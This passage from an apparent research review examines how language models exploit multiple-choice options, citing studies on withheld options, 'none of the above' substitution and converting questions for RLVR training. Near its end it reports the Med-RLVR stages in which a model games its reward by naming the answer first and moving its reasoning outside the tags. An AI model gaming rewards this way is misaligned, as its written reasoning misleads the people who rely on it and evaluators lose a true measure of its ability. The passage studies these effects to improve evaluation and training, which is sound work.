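
Options might also help a model when its own answer is slightly off, because it can pick the closest one. Raman and colleagues found this in about 23 per cent of the cases in which a reasoning model was right with options and wrong without them. The figure was 86 per cent for Gemma-3-12B, a smaller model without built-in reasoning. Near misses therefore explain most of the gap for a few models, but not for reasoning models.

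### Reasoning before the options appear

In the options-delayed test, models without built-in reasoning had to give a single letter as soon as they saw the options. The researchers could test the Qwen3 reasoning models the same way by switching off their reasoning for the second step.

The researchers subtracted each model's choices-only accuracy from its options-first accuracy, and the chance level from its options-delayed accuracy, to isolate what the model gains by combining the stem with the options. After these subtractions, all but one of these models still did better with the options first, and the Qwen3 models gained the most. A model can, for example, substitute each option into an equation from the stem until one works, which takes less skill than solving the equation.

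Delaying the options introduces errors in which a model solves a question but then picks the wrong letter. Among models without built-in reasoning, Llama-3-8B did this 0.8 per cent of the time and Qwen2.5-32B 67.5 per cent. To avoid mistaking these errors for exploitation, Raman and colleagues counted a question as correct if either the written answer or the letter was right. This gives a model two chances to be right in the delayed condition, so the measured gain from seeing the options early is probably an underestimate.

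Raman and colleagues conclude that multiple-choice scores remain a good proxy for practical performance as long as models reason only before they see the options. Most current reasoning models can't meet this condition, because they start reasoning again when the options appear. When the researchers let reasoning models reason both before and after seeing the options, the models did better than when they saw the options from the start. This isn't surprising, since they had two attempts and could study the options during the second.

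Raman and colleagues advise test designers to report reasoning and selection separately, and to write stems that make sense on their own and have a single standard answer. They also warn against relying on harder distractors to prevent exploitation. They base this warning on a comparison of MMLU with MMLU-Pro, so it doesn't cover distractors that a developer has selected using the model's own errors.

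The study's grading method limits what its results show about medicine and law. A program graded the free answers by comparing numbers directly and checking formulas for equivalence. It would mark 0.6667 wrong if the key was 0.67, although the same model would have picked 0.67 from a list. The researchers also left a question out of the no-options comparison if the program couldn't process its correct answer. The comparison therefore consists largely of questions with numbers or formulas as answers, and probably includes few whose answer is a diagnosis or a legal conclusion.

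### Twelve models on medical questions

*From Small to Large* tested twelve models on 2,576 questions from MedQA, MedMCQA and MedBullets, a set of clinical cases written for exam preparation. Their average accuracy was 82.3 per cent with options and 50.9 per cent without.

The table's fourth column shows the result of applying Raman and colleagues' formula to these scores. The last two columns give the average number of tokens per question, including the prompt.

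| Model | With options (%) | Without options (%) | Fall (points) | Fall beyond guessing (points) | Tokens with options | Tokens without options |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MedGemma 4B | 78.8 | 38.8 | 40.0 | 25 | 1,810 | 210 |
| MedGemma 27B | 86.1 | 48.5 | 37.6 | 25 | 1,620 | 180 |
| Qwen 3.5 9B | 83.3 | 46.5 | 36.8 | 23 | 5,730 | 530 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 62.8 | 30.1 | 32.6 | 15 | 1,690 | 390 |
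| Ministral 8B | 72.6 | 41.2 | 31.3 | 17 | 1,870 | 420 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 84.5 | 53.4 | 31.2 | 19 | 1,820 | 570 |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 88.6 | 58.9 | 29.7 | 19 | 1,950 | 1,270 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 88.9 | 60.0 | 28.9 | 19 | 1,890 | 990 |
| Qwen 3.7 Plus | 89.6 | 60.7 | 28.9 | 19 | 2,620 | 1,950 |
| Mistral Large 3 | 84.9 | 57.1 | 27.8 | 17 | 1,680 | 400 |
| GPT-OSS 20B | 77.4 | 49.9 | 27.4 | 15 | 1,890 | 900 |
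| GPT-5.6 Luna | 89.8 | 65.9 | 23.9 | 15 | 1,620 | 490 |

On average, blind guessing would account for about 12 of the 31 points. The other 19 must come from better use of the options, unfair grading, question stems that can't be answered without the options, or some other difference between the two conditions.

Grading errors can't explain much of the fall. Another language model, Claude Sonnet 5, judged whether each free answer matched the key. A licensed veterinarian reviewed 50 of its verdicts and agreed with 49, including all 25 rejections. Because so few rejections were checked, up to 11 per cent of all the judge's rejections could still be wrong. The judge rejected about half of all answers, so even that error rate would lower the average by only five or six points.

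Stems that depend on their options are a bigger concern, because the study didn't remove them. One MedMCQA question asks which of the following is a tool used in gene editing, and the expected answer is CRISPR. Without the list, a model could correctly name a different tool and be marked wrong. Another MedMCQA stem reads "In mandibular primary second molar the true statement is", which nobody could answer without the options. Such stems may be one reason accuracy fell more on MedMCQA (35.6 points) than on MedQA (28.7) or MedBullets (28.4).

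The models may also have reasoned less without options. MedGemma 27B used about 180 tokens per question in that condition, and the questions alone average 82 words, which leaves room for a couple of sentences of reasoning at most. The three models with the largest falls also had the largest proportional drops in token use. The token counts don't show how much less these models reasoned, because prompts may have been longer in the multiple-choice condition, which also included 500 extra questions with research abstracts. Still, shorter reasoning could explain part of the apparent reliance on options.

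*From Small to Large* suggests that medical training makes models rely more on answer choices. Scores fell the most when the options were withheld for the two MedGemma models, which Google specialized for medicine. But the study didn't test the general-purpose Gemma models, and the MedGemma models wrote the least when they had no options. On MedBullets, MedGemma 4B's fall of 28.4 points was average.

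The study also can't show whether reinforcement learning on multiple-choice questions increases reliance on options. It doesn't describe how any of the models were trained. Several have probably had some reinforcement learning, but answering that question would require testing a model like AlphaMed with and without options, both before and after its training.

A further result suggests that the options don't help mainly by letting models guess the missing question. *From Small to Large* also asked each model to reconstruct the stem from the options. Withholding the options lowered accuracy by 25.5 points on questions that a model could reconstruct and by 32.6 points on those it couldn't. If models relied mainly on inferring the question, accuracy should fall more on the questions they could reconstruct. This is only weak evidence, because questions that are easy to reconstruct may also be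 easier to answer.

### Adding options to open-ended questions

Questions written without options avoid the problem of incomplete stems. *Beyond Multiple Choice*, a study of models that read images as well as text, adds options to SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions, and reports that this can raise scores considerably.

In one example, Gemini 2.5 Pro was asked what year William Schwartz discovered that the antibiotic sulfanilamide also acts as a diuretic in people with heart failure. Without the options, it described his observations on hospital patients and answered 1937. With the options, it attributed the 1937 finding to a different researcher, dated Schwartz's publication to 1949 and correctly chose 1949.

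1937 was also on the list, so the model wasn't picking the option closest to its own answer. The options may have helped it retrieve something it had learned, or it may have selected 1949 for some other reason and generated a history to match. Either way, it reached an answer it hadn't produced without the options, and a letter reward would count that answer as knowledge.

### Converting questions for training

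Developers who withhold options in training either discard multiple-choice questions, as the Kimi k1.5 team does, or convert them into questions without options. ByteDance's Seed team had 100,000 science and mathematics problems after cleaning and conversion, according to *Seed1.5-Thinking*. Guo and colleagues describe *Nemotron-CrossThink* (2025) as more selective, since it converts suitable questions and filters out those that depend on their options.

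*FEVO* (2025), which trains models for finance, converts multiple-choice questions to prevent reward hacking. It can turn one question into several by building each new one around a different option. The pregnancy question could yield one about which infections nitrofurantoin treats and another about why physicians avoid doxycycline in pregnancy. This keeps some of the knowledge in the distractors, which would be lost if they were deleted. But *FEVO* warns that a generated question may have no valid answer. Filtering for answers that a program or model can verify left 32,000 questions.

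*Beyond Multiple Choice* gives the most detailed account of how to convert questions. A language model first assigns each question to one of four types, and then rewrites it accordingly:

1. If the answer is a number, the rewritten question specifies the unit. "How much did he pay?" becomes "What was the total amount he paid, in dollars?", so a program only has to compare numbers.
2. If the answer is a short term, the model lists acceptable variants for a program to match.
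3. If the answer is factual but needs a sentence or a list, another language model judges it.
4. If the question would have several valid answers without its options, the options stay and the model under training marks each one true or false.

The pregnancy question belongs to the fourth type because several antibiotics would be acceptable. Six true-or-false judgments have 64 possible combinations, so random marking would have a one in 64 chance of being right. But if a model learns that exactly one option is true, only six combinations remain, and its chance rises back to one in six.

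The models in *Beyond Multiple Choice* mostly didn't exploit this. In 63 to 86 per cent of their wrong answers to such questions, depending on the model, they marked more than one option true. The paper attributes this to a bias towards "true" when models can no longer compare the options. Some distractors may also be partly true. However, these models hadn't trained on the new format, and reinforcement learning could teach them to mark only one option.

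The grader, which combines fixed rules with a language-model judge, was wrong in about 2 per cent of cases. Many of its errors involved notation, such as different ways of writing a range of numbers.

### What conversion costs

The first drawback is that developers have to discard some questions. Raman and colleagues removed questions whose stems contained phrases such as "which of the following" or didn't end in a full stop or question mark. This cut MMLU-Pro from 12,032 questions to 7,130. They note that the filter probably also removed questions they could have converted.

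For tests without options, *Beyond Multiple Choice* uses a language model to filter out unsuitable questions, then runs a second check for questions with more than one valid answer. On a hand-checked sample, the false-positive and false-negative rates were 4 per cent each for MMLU-Pro and 2 per cent each for MMMU, a set of questions about images. The instructions tell the model to reject questions that use "best" or "most likely", on the grounds that these words signal subjective judgment. This may suit a mathematics test, but medical exam questions routinely ask for the best treatment or the most likely diagnosis, so the filter, if applied strictly, would reject many questions that require clinical judgment.

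Rewriting a question can also change what it tests. In one example from *Beyond Multiple Choice*, the original question asks which statement about a molecule's geometry is true, and the correct answer is that both carbon atoms and both oxygen atoms lie in the same plane. The rewritten question asks how those four atoms are arranged, so the model no longer has to work out which atoms to consider by comparing the statements. Guo and colleagues warn that rewriting can introduce made-up content as well.

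If a question converted to open-ended form has several good answers but only one in its key, the grader will reject some good answers. The theory of noisy verifiers allows a rough comparison between these errors and the lucky guesses that conversion prevents. It measures signal quality by *J*, which is one minus the sum of the false-positive and false-negative rates. Blind guessing among four options gives a *J* of 0.75. If a guess on the open-ended version succeeds 1 per cent of the time, conversion improves *J* only if the grader rejects fewer than 24 per cent of good answers. With ten options, the limit is 9 per cent.

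The theory assumes that errors are random, but these rejections wouldn't be random. A model that answers cephalexin to the converted pregnancy question would lose the reward every time, and would learn to recommend nitrofurantoin even where cephalexin is just as good. A developer can catch some of these cases by finding questions where strong models agree on an answer that differs from the key. The Seed team uses this method to find wrong reference answers, which experts then check.

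Conversion also removes the distractors, and with them the chance to expose misconceptions, which is Guo and colleagues' main objection to it. But the lay summary of the conference version of *Reasoning Models Are Test Exploiters* states that the wrong option a model chooses often gives a misleading picture of its mistake. GRPO doesn't use that information anyway, since every wrong option earns the same reward. A good distractor is useful because it leads the model into an error that training can then discourage. Without distractors, the model makes only the errors it would make unprompted, which are the ones users would encounter when they ask open questions.

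Researchers disagree about whether training with options makes models worse at answering without them. *Beyond Multiple Choice* holds that it does. *Extending RLVR to Open-Ended Tasks via Verifiable Multiple-Choice Reformulation* (2025) reports that models improved substantially on open-ended tasks after training only on two-option questions, although it describes these experiments as preliminary. Each option in those questions is a complete response to a user's request, and the model has to pick the better one. Both findings could be right, because comparing complete responses gives a model practice in recognizing a good response, which also helps it write one, while picking a drug from a list of six gives much less of that practice.

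Guo and colleagues found that curated options narrowly beat three kinds of conversion, but the result is inconclusive because four of their five tests were multiple choice. A better experiment would train two copies of one model on the same questions, one with options and one without, then grade both on free answers to questions with complete stems.

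## What replacing the correct answer with "none of the above" shows

Replacing the correct answer with "none of the above" (NOTA) changes a question less than withholding the options, which alters the task, the grading and sometimes the meaning of the stem. The wrong options stay and NOTA becomes the correct answer, so a program can still grade the response by its letter.

The pregnancy question already lists "none of the above" (NOTA) as its last option, so the substitution only requires deleting nitrofurantoin. That leaves ampicillin, ceftriaxone, ciprofloxacin, doxycycline and NOTA. A model that works out from the stem that the woman needs nitrofurantoin sees that it is missing and chooses NOTA. Another model works by elimination and dismisses NOTA as filler. On the original question, it narrowed the options to ampicillin and nitrofurantoin and guessed right half the time. Now it is left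 with ampicillin and gets the question wrong.

The test doesn't separate the two kinds of model perfectly. A model that would have answered cephalexin would also choose NOTA, and so would one that rejected all four drugs for bad reasons. Choosing ceftriaxone could also be reasonable, since it is acceptable in pregnancy and a physician who didn't have nitrofurantoin might give it. NOTA is correct only if "best" means the best of all treatments, not the best of those listed.

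### Sixty-eight medical questions

In *Fidelity of Medical Reasoning in Large Language Models*, a short article in JAMA Network Open, Bedi, Jiang and colleagues (2025) replaced the correct answer with "None of the other answers" in 100 MedQA questions. A clinician checked each question and confirmed that the new option was correct in 68 of them. Six models answered both versions of those 68 questions, with a prompt to reason step by step.

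| Model | Original (%) | After substitution (%) | Fall (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 92.6 | 83.8 | 8.8 |
| o3-mini | 95.6 | 79.4 | 16.2 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Gemini 2.0 Flash, GPT-4o | 85.3 to 92.6 | 48.5 to 61.8 | 26.5, 33.8 and 36.8 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 80.9 | 42.6 | 38.2 |

The third row groups three models because the article's text and table disagree about which model had which fall.

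The two reasoning models, DeepSeek-R1 and o3-mini, lost an average of 12.5 percentage points. The other four models lost an average of 33.8, although they also wrote out their reasoning. DeepSeek-R1's drop was six questions out of 68, with a published confidence interval of 2.7 to 18.9 points. The published intervals all use multiples of 1/74 rather than 1/68, so they seem to come from a slightly different set of questions. The gap between the two groups is too large to be sampling error, but the models also differ in developer, size and training data.

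Blind guessing can't explain the larger falls. If the questions had four options, Llama's 80.9 per cent is about 75 per cent after correction for chance. A model that solved 75 per cent of the questions, guessed on the rest and never guessed NOTA would still score 75 per cent after the substitution. Llama scored 42.6 per cent, so it had previously answered many of the questions it now got wrong by some method that beats blind guessing.

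Bedi and colleagues think that method was pattern matching. They argue that a model that reasons should do equally well on both versions, because both require the same clinical reasoning. The scores alone are not enough to support that inference.

### The same test on general questions

In *None of the Above, Less of the Right*, Tam, Wu and colleagues (2025) tested 28 models on MMLU. In one version "none of the above" replaces the correct answer, and in another it replaces a randomly chosen distractor, so the original answer is still correct.

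| Model | Original (%) | NOTA as the key (%) | NOTA as a distractor (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.0 Flash (experimental) | 93.4 | 59.2 | 86.2 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 90.8 | 65.7 | 85.2 |
| GPT-4o mini | 89.2 | 48.7 | 82.8 |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 80.2 | 20.6 | 76.0 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 79.5 | 31.6 | 71.8 |
| Average of 28 models | 73.8 | 35.0 | 67.4 |

Including "none of the above" as an option lowers a model's score by about six points, while making it the correct answer lowers the score by almost 39. The loss also depends on the subject. According to the paper's main text, scores fell by 18 per cent in college mathematics and by 66 per cent in business ethics (the abstract gives smaller figures, in the same order). Tam and colleagues suggest that a model calculates its answer to a mathematics problem before looking for it among the options, whereas in ethics it compares the options with one another.

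In *WiCkeD*, Elhady, Agirre and Artetxe replaced a random option with NOTA, so NOTA was the correct answer about as often as any other option. Across six question sets, the accuracy of 18 open-weight models fell by an average of 12.1 points. This is fairly close to the drop of about 14 points that Tam and colleagues' averages would predict for four-option questions. On three sets derived from MMLU, accuracy fell about as much with step-by-step reasoning as without it.

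### The least incorrect option

An earlier paper proposed an explanation for such falls. A model only has to rank the options and pick the top one to answer an ordinary multiple-choice question, but to choose "none of the above" it must also judge whether the top option is correct. Ordinary questions always include a correct answer, so neither an exam score nor a reward for picking the correct letter depends on that judgment.

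Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2024), in *LLMs May Perform MCQA by Selecting the Least Incorrect Option*, tested this on samples from MMLU and MedMCQA. For each model they kept only the questions that it answered correctly in every order of the options, which excludes most lucky guesses and position preferences. They then changed those questions in three ways:

- They presented each option on its own and asked whether it was correct. Llama 3 70B accepted more than 90 per cent of the right answers but rejected only 42 per cent of the wrong ones. GPT-4o rejected 73 per cent of the wrong ones on MMLU and 80 per cent on MedMCQA.
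- They replaced the key with NOTA. GPT-4o chose it about 60 per cent of the time on both sets, and Llama 3 8B about 20 per cent.
- They replaced the key with meaningless tokens and allowed the reply "no answer". GPT-4o gave that reply in about 60 per cent of cases, and GPT-4o mini in about 33.

Wang and colleagues conclude that a model can consistently pick the right option without identifying the others as wrong. NOTA doesn't appear in the first experiment, so a bias against NOTA can't explain its result. However, models tend to answer "true" when they can't compare options, as *Beyond Multiple Choice* also reported, and Llama's figures appear to fit this pattern closely.

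The hypothesis also does not specify how the model produces the ranking. A model might reason correctly to nitrofurantoin and still call ampicillin a correct answer when asked about it alone. Its choice on the original question would then be based on sound reasoning, even though it failed this test.

### Reluctance to choose NOTA

Some models score below chance when "none of the above" replaces the correct answer, which ignorance alone can't explain. Sánchez Salido, Gonzalo and Marco (2025), in *None of the Others*, used 13,346 questions from MMLU and 950 from an unpublished Spanish university-entrance exam. On the English MMLU questions, GPT-3.5 Turbo's accuracy fell from 66 per cent to 9 per cent after the replacement. Random guessing among four options would score 25 per cent, so GPT-3.5 must have been avoiding the new option or favouring a particular wrong answer. Sánchez Salido and colleagues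 suggest that models learn in pretraining that such an option is rarely correct.

A model with that expectation could fail the test even if it reasons well. Suppose it works out an answer and doesn't find it on the list. Either NOTA is the key or the model has made a mistake. Let π be the share of questions listing NOTA on which NOTA is the key, and let *m* be how often the model's own answer is missing from the list when another option is the key. If its answer is always missing when NOTA is the key, then

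$$\Pr[\text{NOTA is the key} \mid \text{answer not listed}] = \frac{\pi}{\pi + (1-\pi)\,m}$$

With π at 5 per cent and *m* at 10 per cent, the probability is only 34 per cent, so if one listed option looks much more likely than the others, it is the better choice. With *m* at 1 per cent, the probability rises to 84 per cent. In mathematics, *m* should be low because a capable model seldom reaches an unlisted answer by mistake. In medicine it should be higher, because a model can settle on cephalexin when the examiner listed nitrofurantoin. This difference in *m* would produce the pattern across subjects that Tam and colleagues found, even if the models reasoned equally well in every subject.

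The most direct way to test for reluctance is to keep the questions the same and change only the instructions. In *Wait, that's not an option*, Góral, Wiśnios and colleagues (2024) gave models simple sums with two wrong answers and told them to reply only with A or B. A model passed if it pointed out the problem or gave the correct sum. Claude 3.5 Sonnet passed 0.1 per cent of the time, but 99 per cent when the prompt added that the answer might not be among the options. The hint can't have improved its arithmetic, so the failures came almost entirely from following the instruction. GPT-4o stayed below 1 per cent even with the hint, although it chose correctly every time when one of the two options was right.

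The wording of the replacement option also affects scores. In Tam and colleagues' experiments, a Llama model with 8 billion parameters scored 32.3 per cent when the option read "None of the above" and 13.4 per cent when it read "Answer not found". *Is Large Language Model Performance on Reasoning Tasks Impacted by Different Ways Questions Are Asked?* (2025) compared two phrasings on five-option mathematics problems in which the last option was always correct. GPT-3.5 scored 32.3 per cent with "None of the above" and 16.7 per cent with "Something else". With eleven options, scores were about equally low for both phrasings.

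Worked examples can also make some models more likely to choose NOTA. Wang and colleagues added sample questions whose correct answer was NOTA to the prompt, then tested models on MMLU questions with the correct answer replaced by NOTA. GPT-3.5's score rose from 23.7 to 48.5 per cent, but Llama 2 13B's score fell from 17.2 to 6.7 per cent.

Reluctance to choose NOTA is only part of the explanation. A model that never chose NOTA should do slightly better when NOTA replaces a distractor, because there is one fewer wrong option it might choose. The 28 models in Tam and colleagues' study did about six points worse on average after this replacement, so they must sometimes choose NOTA when the correct answer is listed.

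### Options that become defensible

Replacing the correct answer with "none of the above" can make the second-best option a reasonable choice. One MMLU question asks for the name of an unborn vertebrate that has developed the basic structure of its kind. The correct answer is "a fetus", and one of the wrong options is "an embryo". Once "a fetus" is removed, "an embryo" is a fair answer, so a model that chooses it hasn't necessarily reasoned badly.

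Studies differ in whether and how they check that "none of the above" is correct after the substitution. In Bedi and colleagues' study, a clinician confirmed only 68 of 100 medical questions, which suggests that automatic substitution would give many medical questions a doubtful key. Tam and colleagues used GPT-4o to select suitable questions, and it accepted 73 per cent in science and technology but only about half in the social sciences. On a sample of 200, GPT-4o agreed with human judgments 72.4 per cent of the time. The paper also reports a Cohen's κ of 0.82 for this sample, which can't be right, since κ can't exceed the raw rate of agreement. Sánchez Salido and colleagues removed questions that already had options such as "none of the above" but didn't check for defensible distractors, so the falls in accuracy they report are probably too large.

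Kim and Jung (2026), in *Penalty-Framed No-Valid-Option MCQA*, show how much such a filter matters. They deleted the key from 1,237 ten-option mathematics questions in MMLU-Pro. Using two language models to help find problems but making the final decisions themselves, they excluded 47 questions with wrong keys and 72 with another option that might be correct. One excluded question asks for the ratio of 15 toucans to 60 parrots. Its key is 1:04, but 15:60 is also an option.

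After filtering, GPT-5 chose a wrong option on 10.2 per cent of the questions it had reliably solved with the correct answer present, down from 13.5 per cent. For Gemini 3.0 Flash, the figure fell from 13.0 to 9.1 per cent. So roughly a quarter to a third of these models' apparent failures came from faulty questions, even in mathematics. Filtering had less effect on weaker models. GPT-4.1-nano's rate fell from 47.3 to 45.5 per cent.

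### Stating a penalty for a wrong choice

Kim and Jung let models choose one of the nine remaining options or reply "ABSTAIN", instead of adding NOTA to the list. Under the scoring rule in the prompt, a correct answer earned 4 points, a wrong one lost 1 and abstaining scored 0. No listed option was correct, so abstaining was always the best reply. The penalty was only stated in the prompt, unlike the abstention rewards that developers use in training.

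The table gives the share of questions on which each model chose a wrong option after the correct answer was removed. It includes only questions that the model had answered correctly in all three runs with the correct answer present. For the third column, the prompt included an instruction to abstain if none of the choices was correct. For the last column, the prompt included only the scoring rule.

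| Model | Original accuracy (%) | Wrong choice, with the instruction (%) | Wrong choice, scoring rule only (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | 97.5 | 12.8 | 23.5 |
| GPT-5-nano | 94.1 | 15.5 | 23.4 |
| Gemini 3.0 Flash | 96.2 | 9.1 | 31.2 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 96.5 | 13.6 | 21.7 |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 95.3 | 27.6 | 41.1 |
| GPT-4.1-nano | 78.1 | 45.5 | 75.7 |

Kim and Jung tested Claude Sonnet 5 only with the instruction, and it chose a wrong option on 19.4 per cent of the questions it had reliably solved.

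No model's rate varied by more than 1.5 percentage points across penalties of half a point, one point and two points. But all three penalties are mild. With 4 points at stake, a penalty of *w* makes answering worthwhile when the chance of being right exceeds *w*/(4 + *w*), which is 11, 20 and 33 per cent for the three penalties. A model that gave its top option a 40 per cent chance should therefore answer in every case. The experiment shows that models don't adjust within this range, but gives little evidence of how they would respond to a penalty of 10 or 20 points.

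This is the best-controlled evidence that the problem is real. The models had solved the questions several times, the prompt allowed them to abstain, and most of the defensible options had been removed. The models still picked a wrong option on about one question in ten at best. Some may have answered the original questions by picking the option nearest to a rough estimate, which would fail once the correct option was gone. The GPT-5 and Gemini models ran at a low reasoning setting, so longer reasoning might have reduced the errors.

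Outside mathematics, the rates were much higher. On 340 filtered MMLU questions from many subjects, GPT-5-mini chose a wrong option on 42.2 per cent of the questions it had reliably solved, and the small open model Qwen3-8B did so on 32.7 per cent. These questions had three options left, while the mathematics questions had nine, so subject matter may not explain all of the difference.

### Memorised answers

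A model that had memorised a question and its answer would also do worse when that answer was removed. Sánchez Salido and colleagues tested for this by comparing MMLU, which is public, with their own unpublished exam. In each exam's original language, models lost an average of 57 per cent of their score on MMLU and 50 per cent on the unpublished exam. Contamination may explain the seven-point gap, but so may differences in difficulty and subject. Memory of particular questions can't be the main cause of the drop, since scores also halved on the unpublished exam.

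A second comparison points the same way. If models relied on remembered wording, their scores should fall less on translated questions, which they are less likely to have seen. Their scores fell slightly more. On MMLU, the drop was 58.4 per cent in the Spanish translation and 56.9 per cent in the original English. On the private exam, it was 50.2 per cent in the English translation and 49.8 per cent in the original Spanish. The paper's abstract says the drop was larger in the original language and presents this as a sign of contamination, but the paper's averages don't support that.

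The same paper ranks models by the percentage of their original score that they lost, and treats a small loss as a sign of reasoning. On the English MMLU questions, DeepSeek-R1-70B ranked first, falling from 72 to 60 per cent, and o3-mini ranked second, falling from 89 to 65. Llama-2-7B, an old and weak model, ranked third of 16, falling from 40 to 29 per cent, ahead of GPT-4o, which fell from 84 to 58. Llama-2-7B had few correct answers to lose, so its small loss is not a sign of robust reasoning.

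### People find these questions harder too

Educational researchers have studied NOTA for decades. In an experiment by DiBattista and colleagues, cited by Tam and colleagues, students averaged 61.4 per cent on ordinary questions and 41.8 per cent when NOTA was the key. They lost about a third of their score, compared with about half for the 28 language models. The students and the models answered different questions, so the two losses aren't directly comparable, but teachers wouldn't conclude from the students' loss that a third of their correct answers had involved no reasoning. Educational researchers also warn that NOTA can overstate what students know, because those who know too little to name the answer can still reject every option and get credit for choosing NOTA.

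Góral and colleagues gave 50 people 27 ordinary questions and three with no correct option. On average, participants answered 26.5 of the ordinary questions correctly but noticed the problem in 2.02 of the other three, so they accepted a wrong option about a third of the time when there was no right one. Fourteen people missed all three. The paper states that over 80 per cent of participants struggled, but these figures mean that at most 21 of the 50 can have missed any.

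### Training on questions with NOTA

Tam and colleagues trained Llama 3 8B on MMLU's training questions in three versions: with the original options, with NOTA as the correct answer, and with NOTA as a distractor. The model wrote eight responses to each, and they kept only questions with both right and wrong responses. Supervised fine-tuning taught the model to imitate a correct response, and direct preference optimization (DPO) taught it to prefer correct responses to wrong ones. The baseline is the same model after fine-tuning on questions without NOTA.

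| Test | Baseline (%) | Supervised (%) | DPO (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU, original | 63.2 | 62.5 | 63.6 |
| MMLU, NOTA as the key | 28.5 | 49.5 | 57.7 |
| MMLU, NOTA as a distractor | 64.1 | 55.0 | 54.7 |
| GPQA, original | 31.3 | 32.3 | 29.8 |
| GPQA, NOTA as the key | 18.2 | 24.2 | 38.9 |
| GPQA, NOTA as a distractor | 39.0 | 34.9 | 30.0 |

DPO doubled the model's score on MMLU questions where "none of the above" was the correct answer, but hardly changed its accuracy on the original questions. The model learned from its own responses, so it can't have learned much about the subjects. Much of the baseline's drop in accuracy when "none of the above" replaced the correct answer must therefore have come from a habit that training could change.

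Part of the improvement came from a new tendency to choose NOTA too often, which lowered scores by about nine points on both sets when NOTA was a distractor. DPO raised average accuracy across the two NOTA versions of MMLU from 46.3 to 56.2 per cent, but a model that always chose NOTA would average 50 per cent. On GPQA, the trained model averaged only 34.5 per cent.

Reinforcement learning that rewards the correct letter could teach a model either to ignore "none of the above" (NOTA) or to choose it on sight, just as an uneven answer key can teach a model to favour A. If NOTA is never correct in the training questions, a model earns more reward by ignoring it. If NOTA is correct whenever it appears, a model can earn the reward by always choosing it. A developer who adds such questions should make NOTA the correct answer about as often as any other option.

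Góral and colleagues provide the closest evidence on how training changes this behaviour. They tested the same model families at different stages of training on sums with no correct option. Without a hint, the base version of Qwen2-Math-7B passed 99 per cent of the time, and the version aligned with human preferences passed 16 per cent of the time. DeepSeekMath-7B passed 92 per cent of the time as a base model, 12 per cent after instruction tuning and 100 per cent after alignment. Base models may do well only because they ignore the instruction to reply with A or B and write out the sum. These training stages also mix many kinds of data, so the results don't isolate the effect of reinforcement learning on multiple-choice questions.

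The medical and MMLU comparisons can't isolate the effect of reinforcement learning either, because they compare different models. The small drops in accuracy for DeepSeek-R1 and o3-mini would make sense if reinforcement learning had taught them to work out an answer before looking for it among the options, but longer reasoning or better knowledge could have the same effect. DeepSeek-R1 is also a counterexample to the simplest worry about rewarding models for choosing the correct letter. It was trained with such a reward on multiple-choice science questions, yet its accuracy fell the least of the six models on the medical questions.

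A direct test would give the same model each question twice, once with NOTA as the correct answer and once with NOTA as a distractor, both before and after RLVR. It would measure how much more often the model chooses NOTA when NOTA is correct. A model that always or never chooses NOTA would score zero. If the difference shrank during training while ordinary accuracy rose, the model would have become better at picking from a list but worse at noticing that the right answer isn't on it.

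## How the written reasoning changes during training

Rewarding the correct letter also changes the reasoning a model writes before its final answer. In one training run on medical questions, the model began to name its answer at the start of its reasoning and explain it afterwards.

### Why the trace can change

An answer-only reward does not depend on the trace, so training does not directly favor keeping a careful argument when a single sentence leads to the same letter.

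Weaker influences, such as length, can then shape the trace. The version of GRPO that Liu and colleagues used for AlphaMed divides each response's contribution by its number of tokens. Each token in a correct 50-token response is therefore reinforced four times as strongly as a token in a correct 200-token response to the same question. This favours short responses among the correct ones and long responses among the wrong ones, and it isn't obvious which effect will be stronger. *Concise Reasoning via Reinforcement Learning* (2025) derives the same preference for short correct responses.

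*Likelihood-Based Reward Designs for General LLM Reasoning* (2026) describes models rewarded according to the probability they gave the reference answer. Their reasoning traces shrank early in training and grew back only on tasks with checkable answers. The paper suggests that the traces shrank because, before training, the models predicted answers better after short traces, so training pushed them to write less.

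### The six stages of Med-RLVR

Zhang and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-3B, a base model not yet trained to follow instructions, on MedQA's training questions without worked explanations. They prompted it to reason inside one pair of tags and answer inside another, and gave a reward of −1 to responses that broke this format.

They used proximal policy optimization (PPO), an older relative of GRPO. PPO trains a second network to predict the reward, and the advantage depends on how far the actual reward exceeds the prediction. The model went through the questions ten times, and Zhang and colleagues divide what it wrote into six stages:

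1. Format failure: the model writes a short answer without the tags. Asked how to manage a man who injects drugs, it attributes his high blood sugar to drug use, judges the problem resolved and recommends monitoring.
2. Verbose formatter: the model uses the tags but writes at length. For a man who passes little urine two weeks after a heart procedure, it summarizes the findings, starts assessing the options one by one and answers cholesterol embolization.
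3. Concise structurer: the reasoning gets shorter. For a man with chest pain who already takes aspirin, the model recommends clopidogrel and a beta-blocker, then dismisses each of the other four options as not the best choice.
4. Direct answer hacker: the trace shrinks drastically and opens with the answer. For a man with itchy, watery eyes, the model immediately names ketotifen eye drops. It may also begin by stating that the correct answer is C and then explain why.
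5. Step-by-step exploit: the model moves its reasoning in front of the opening tag. For a woman with abdominal pain, it goes through the options there and writes only "Obstruction of the cystic duct" inside the tags.
6. Reintegrated reasoning: the reasoning returns to its proper place but stays brief. On the chest-pain question, the model now notes that the man needs a drug against clotting and that clopidogrel is a common one. Some responses still exploit the reward.

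On the chest-pain question, the model mentioned all five options at stage 3 but only clopidogrel at stage 6. The text it dropped wasn't especially good. It had dismissed propranolol, a beta-blocker, just after recommending beta-blockers, and it didn't mention the man's asthma, which is a sound reason to avoid propranolol.

Zhang and colleagues count stage 5 as reward hacking, although reasoning before the tag earns no more reward than reasoning inside it. The model had returned to longer reasoning after a stage with very little, perhaps because writing out the steps helped it find the right letter. They give one example per stage and don't report how common each pattern was, so the boundaries between stages are partly a matter of judgment.

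### Answering first

A language model writes its text in order, so an explanation that follows the answer can't have helped to produce it. Someone reading the trace to find out how the model chose would therefore learn little from it. An early answer isn't necessarily a guess, though, since a physician might also think of ketotifen at once and give reasons only when asked.

Zhang and colleagues had not seen reports of this behaviour in mathematics or coding. They suggest that the listed options narrow the possible answers so much that responses that answer early often earn the reward, so training reinforces them. The subject may also matter, since many medical questions require recall, while a calculation usually needs intermediate steps.

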